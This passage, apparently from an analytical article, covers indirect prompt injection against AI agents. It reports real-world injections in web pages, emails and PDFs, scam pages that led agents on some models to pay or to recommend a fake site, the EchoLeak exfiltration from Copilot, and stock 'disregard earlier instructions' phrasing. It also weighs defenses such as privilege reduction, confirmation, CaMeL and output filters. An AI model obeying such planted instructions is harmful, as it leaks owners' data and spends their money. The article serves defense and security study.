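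The researchers call their count a lower bound because the search could miss disguised wordings, other languages and text inside images, and because a malicious site could show its injection only to AI agents. Common Crawl also contains little from social media or from behind a login, and no private email. The excerpt OpenAI published of the office email that worked against ChatGPT contains no order to ignore earlier instructions, so this search would probably have missed the email even on a public page.

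Google searched several Common Crawl snapshots in a similar way, using known phrases first, then its Gemini model and finally human reviewers. It found mostly pranks, experiments and attempts to promote websites. The few attempts to steal data were crude, and Google saw no significant use of the more advanced methods researchers had published in 2025. The number of injections it classed as malicious rose 32 percent between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gives no counts, so the starting number could have been very small, and its search had the same blind spot.

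### Criminals start to experiment

Other evidence comes from security companies, which sell protection against these attacks and so have a reason to make them sound serious. Even so, the companies have been fairly restrained in describing the damage so far.

Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground* describes tools on criminal forums that plant injections in emails, PDF files, calendar invitations and web pages. Subscriptions start at about $150 a month. Proofpoint regards the tools as experimental, and suspects that most criminals have not switched to attacking AI systems because attacking people still works so well. The antivirus products on VirusTotal did not flag one of the PDFs, which contained an injection but no malware. The injection was a blunt instruction to send out spreadsheets, which a prompt filter would have been much more likely to catch.

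Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes two live scams. In one, a fake software documentation page instructed visiting agents to buy a $3 license. Zscaler tested the page in a sandbox, using an agent that could make payments and had no spending limit. The agent paid when run on four of the 26 models tested. The scammer's cryptocurrency wallet had received money, but in larger amounts than the page requested, so there is no evidence that a real agent paid.

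The other scam impersonated a cryptocurrency service and told models to recommend the fake site. None of the 26 models accepted the fake site when they could compare it with the real one. Without the real site, the fake one fooled two models, each in a different version of the test. The hidden text began with a familiar order to disregard earlier instructions, so a signature filter could have caught it.

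Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research group, found a fraudulent advertisement with 24 hidden attempts to make an AI reviewer approve it, some of them disguised to avoid keyword matching. Unit 42 knows of no case in which this kind of attack succeeded against a working ad reviewer.

Confirmed victims are still rare. Darktrace's *Comment les attaques par injection de prompt transmises par email peuvent cibler* (2026) put their number at only a handful in May. In November, Underhill (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, noted that Proofpoint had not established that the techniques it found were widely used. The true number could be higher, since the owner of a hijacked assistant may never notice.

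### EchoLeak

In 2025, the security company Aim Labs demonstrated EchoLeak, the best-known flaw in a deployed assistant. A single email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, which has access to a company's mail and documents, send private data to an outsider. Darktrace calls the flaw "zero-click" because the victim did not have to open a link or approve anything.

Like the assistant in the email example, Copilot combined a stranger's text with the owner's private material and could send information out. Aim Labs reported that the email got past Microsoft's prompt injection classifier. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said it knew of no affected customers.

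EchoLeak shows that a skilled attacker could get past a learned filter in a major commercial product without the special access that many laboratory attackers have. It is one case, and it does not reveal how many other emails the classifier stopped.

### How much a filter stops in practice

Most of the real attackers found so far appear to be unskilled. They reuse old wordings, and a signature filter would stop many of their attempts. But researchers found most of those attempts with signatures, so they may have missed attackers who use new wordings.

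The number of attempts stopped is also a poor measure of the losses prevented. Suppose a filter stops all 990 crude injections that reach an agent but none of the 10 carefully written ones. It has stopped 99 percent of the attacks. But if the model would have ignored 985 of the crude ones anyway, the filter prevented only 5 hijackings, and the 10 careful attacks may cause more damage than those 5 would have. The commercial models in the web study ignored nearly all injections without any filter. A filter for known phrases therefore helps most when the model is weak at resisting injections.

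Attackers may also improve quickly. Google expects more and better attacks as agents become more valuable targets and as criminals automate their work. Someone who can rent an injection tool for $150 a month does not need the skill to build one.

### Fewer powers while reading

An operator can reduce the damage from an attack without recognizing it, most simply by limiting what the agent can do. Forcepoint, another security company, found ten injections on the web aimed at committing fraud, destroying data and stealing access keys. Mayur Sewani, a Forcepoint researcher, told Infosecurity Magazine that "a browser AI that can only summarize is low-risk" (*Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents*).

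David C recommends a rule from a discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. A stranger has no right to search the owner's mailbox or send mail from it, so an assistant reading a stranger's email should not be able to do either.

In the email example, the software would withdraw both tools before passing the stranger's message to the model. The model might still try to follow the instruction to forward the sales figures, but it would have no way to find or send them, however the stranger worded the message. The software also has to keep the tools unavailable for as long as the message remains in the model's input, since the model could otherwise act on it later.

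This rule can make an assistant much less useful. If its owner asks it to send a price list to everyone who requests one, the assistant must read strangers' mail and then send replies. A developer could allow a narrower action, such as replying to the sender with that one document. An attacker could then obtain the price list, which the owner already sends to anyone who asks.

Limits on amounts work similarly. OpenAI compares an agent to a customer service worker who can give refunds, and whose employer caps them in software because it expects customers to sometimes deceive the worker. A cap does not prevent every loss. Amit Banker of Zscaler told SC Media that the scammers may have asked for only $1 to $5 to stay within agents' spending limits. A limit of $20 a day would still let a $3 payment through, but an agent could not lose more than $20 before someone had a chance to notice.

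### Asking the owner first

An agent can keep a dangerous tool if the software requires the owner's approval before each use. When the assistant tries to send the sales figures to an unfamiliar address, the owner sees the address and refuses. The software should show the address and attachment from the tool call itself, because a hijacked model could describe them misleadingly.

Asking an owner to confirm each action has the same base-rate problem as a filter's alarms. If an owner gets 50 requests a day and one in 10,000 is malicious, a malicious request will appear about once in 200 days. By then, many people will be clicking "approve" without reading. Others turn the requests off. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, reports that Manifold Security found a flaw in Anthropic's browser assistant that let another browser extension trigger some of the assistant's tasks. Manifold rated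 the flaw high severity by default and critical if the user had set the assistant to act without asking.

OpenAI uses its source-and-sink analysis to reduce how often the assistant asks its owner for confirmation. The assistant doesn't need to ask if it reads a hostile web page but sends nothing, or if it sends an email after reading only the owner's request. The software needs to step in only when untrusted text could influence a sink, such as a tool that sends data to a third party.

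Opening a link can be such a sink, because a web address can contain data. If an assistant visits an address with the sales figures in it, whoever runs that website receives the figures. OpenAI's Safe Url is designed to detect when an address would give a third party something the assistant learned in the conversation. ChatGPT then either shows the user the information and asks for permission, or blocks the link and tells the agent to find another way to do the task.

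OpenAI applies the same mechanism to page visits and bookmarks in its Atlas browser and to searches in its Deep Research tool. It says that the model refuses most of the attacks the company knows of, and that Safe Url is for the rest. The post gives no figures for how often Safe Url misses a leak or interrupts a harmless task. Private information in an address may also be hard to detect when the agent has reworded it.

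### CaMeL and the email assistant

CaMeL, which researchers at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, goes further by preventing untrusted text from choosing the agent's actions. David C calls it one of the first major publications on defending against prompt injection through design.

CaMeL uses two models. The first receives the owner's request and writes a short program that lists the steps of the task, but it never reads emails or web pages. The second extracts information from the untrusted text but has no tools. Ordinary software runs the program and passes information between the steps.

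Suppose the owner asks the assistant to send Priya the document she requested in her last email.

1. The first model writes a program that finds Priya's latest email, extracts the name of the document, retrieves it and sends it to Priya's address in the owner's contacts.
2. The software runs the search and gives the email to the second model, which returns the name of a document.
3. The software retrieves that document. It also records where each piece of information came from and who is allowed to have it.
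4. Before sending anything, the software checks these records against rules that the developer has written.

If the email contains an order to forward the sales figures to a stranger, nothing happens, because the program has no such step and the second model cannot add one. An injection can still affect what the second model returns. For example, someone who has hijacked Priya's account could make the model return the name of the salary file instead of the document she wanted. In the fourth step, which exists for this case, the software stops or asks the owner if the records show that Priya may not see the salary file.

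On AgentDojo's simulated office tasks, an agent with CaMeL completed 77 percent, compared with 84 percent without a defense. In Nasr and colleagues' tests, two of the detectors cut completed tasks from 74 to 39 percent, and attackers still got past both. The agents and conditions differed, but the comparison at least shows that a defense built into the design doesn't have to reduce task completion more than a filter does.

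The developers describe the 77 percent as tasks solved with provable security. The guarantee covers the order of the steps and the rules about data, and it depends on the quality of those rules. Someone has to write them for every tool, and a rule that requires the owner's confirmation too often has the same weakness as any other confirmation. Some requests also don't fit the design. If the owner asks the assistant to do whatever an email says, the first model cannot write the program without knowing what is in the email.

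CaMeL does not protect the content of an answer, either, so instructions hidden in a CV can still produce a flattering summary.

### Nine defenses and three known secrets

Arguments for checks in ordinary code often rely on *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, the April 2026 study with the 500-round campaigns. It tested nine configurations of a chatbot built on Gemini 2.5 Pro with more than 20,000 attacks. Google's safety filters were turned off, and the system prompt contained three secrets, such as an access code. An attacking program sent ten messages per round and revised the most successful ones.

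The table shows when each defense first suffered a near-complete leak.

| Defense | Round |
|---|---|
| None | 9 |
| Input filter (patterns, then a language model) | 39 |
| Security rules in the system prompt | 49 |
| Tags marking the user's text as data | 84 |
| System prompt ranked above the user | 247 |
| Security rules before and after the user's text | 277 |
| All of the above, combined | none in 500 |
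| Output filter, alone or with all the others | none in 500 |

The input filter failed first, after about 390 attacks. The output filter, which blocks any reply that repeats part of the system prompt, had no leaks in 15,000 attacks. The paper describes these attacks as six runs of 5,000, which would total 30,000, so the 15,000 may refer to each of the two configurations with an output filter.

The perfect score is weaker evidence than it appears, because the output filter and the researchers' count of leaks relied on nearly the same test. The researchers counted a leak only if a reply contained the exact text of a secret, the chatbot's name or a phrase from the system prompt, so the filter would have stopped almost any leak they could count. A reply that paraphrased or encoded a secret would have passed the filter and not been counted. The attacking program also used this count to choose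 which attacks to develop, so producing disguised leaks gave an attack no advantage. The researchers acknowledge that exact matching can miss such leaks. In the SaTML contest, where every team could check replies for one known secret, attackers eventually broke all 44 defenses.

The combination without an output filter also did better than the paper's conclusion suggests. It leaked something in 23 of 5,000 attacks, but no leak included a whole secret, since the worst score was 0.10 and each secret counted for 0.30. The study does not show how much the input filter contributed. Most of its researchers work for Swept AI, which sells security testing, and the paper recommends the company's product.

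An output filter also requires a definition of what to block. A fixed pattern can match an access code, but sales figures are harder to filter because they change every week and the assistant may have good reason to mention them. For an email assistant, the equivalent check is to have code compare the destination with a list of approved addresses. The study's simplest advice is to keep secrets out of the prompt, since a model cannot leak an access code it never received.

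### What is left for an input filter

An input filter can still protect the answers that limits on actions do not cover. On the web, attempts to promote something outnumbered attempts to steal data by 1,521 to 13. Promotional attempts may involve no tool call that software could block, so even a filter with modest recall can help. A filter can also look for hidden text, not just phrases. About 87 percent of the injections in the web study were invisible to human visitors, and software can remove hidden text without judging what it says, though this may also remove some useful information.

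For agents that can send data or spend money, a filter works better alongside limits on actions than in place of them. It can remove crude attacks with little computation, so the owner has fewer questions to answer and relies less on rules that may contain mistakes. The owner can also see from the filter's log that someone is trying out attacks. Vercel's firewall played a similar role during React2Shell, when a second layer protected customers from requests that got past it.

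The other measures also make false alarms less harmful. Instead of blocking a suspicious document, the software could let the agent read it with its sending and payment tools turned off. The agent could still summarize all 9,999 documents that the filter wrongly flagged in the earlier example of a million, and the owner would have to step in only when a task needed one of the disabled tools. An operator could then use a stricter filter, but only the limits that apply to every document would restrict an attack that the filter missed.
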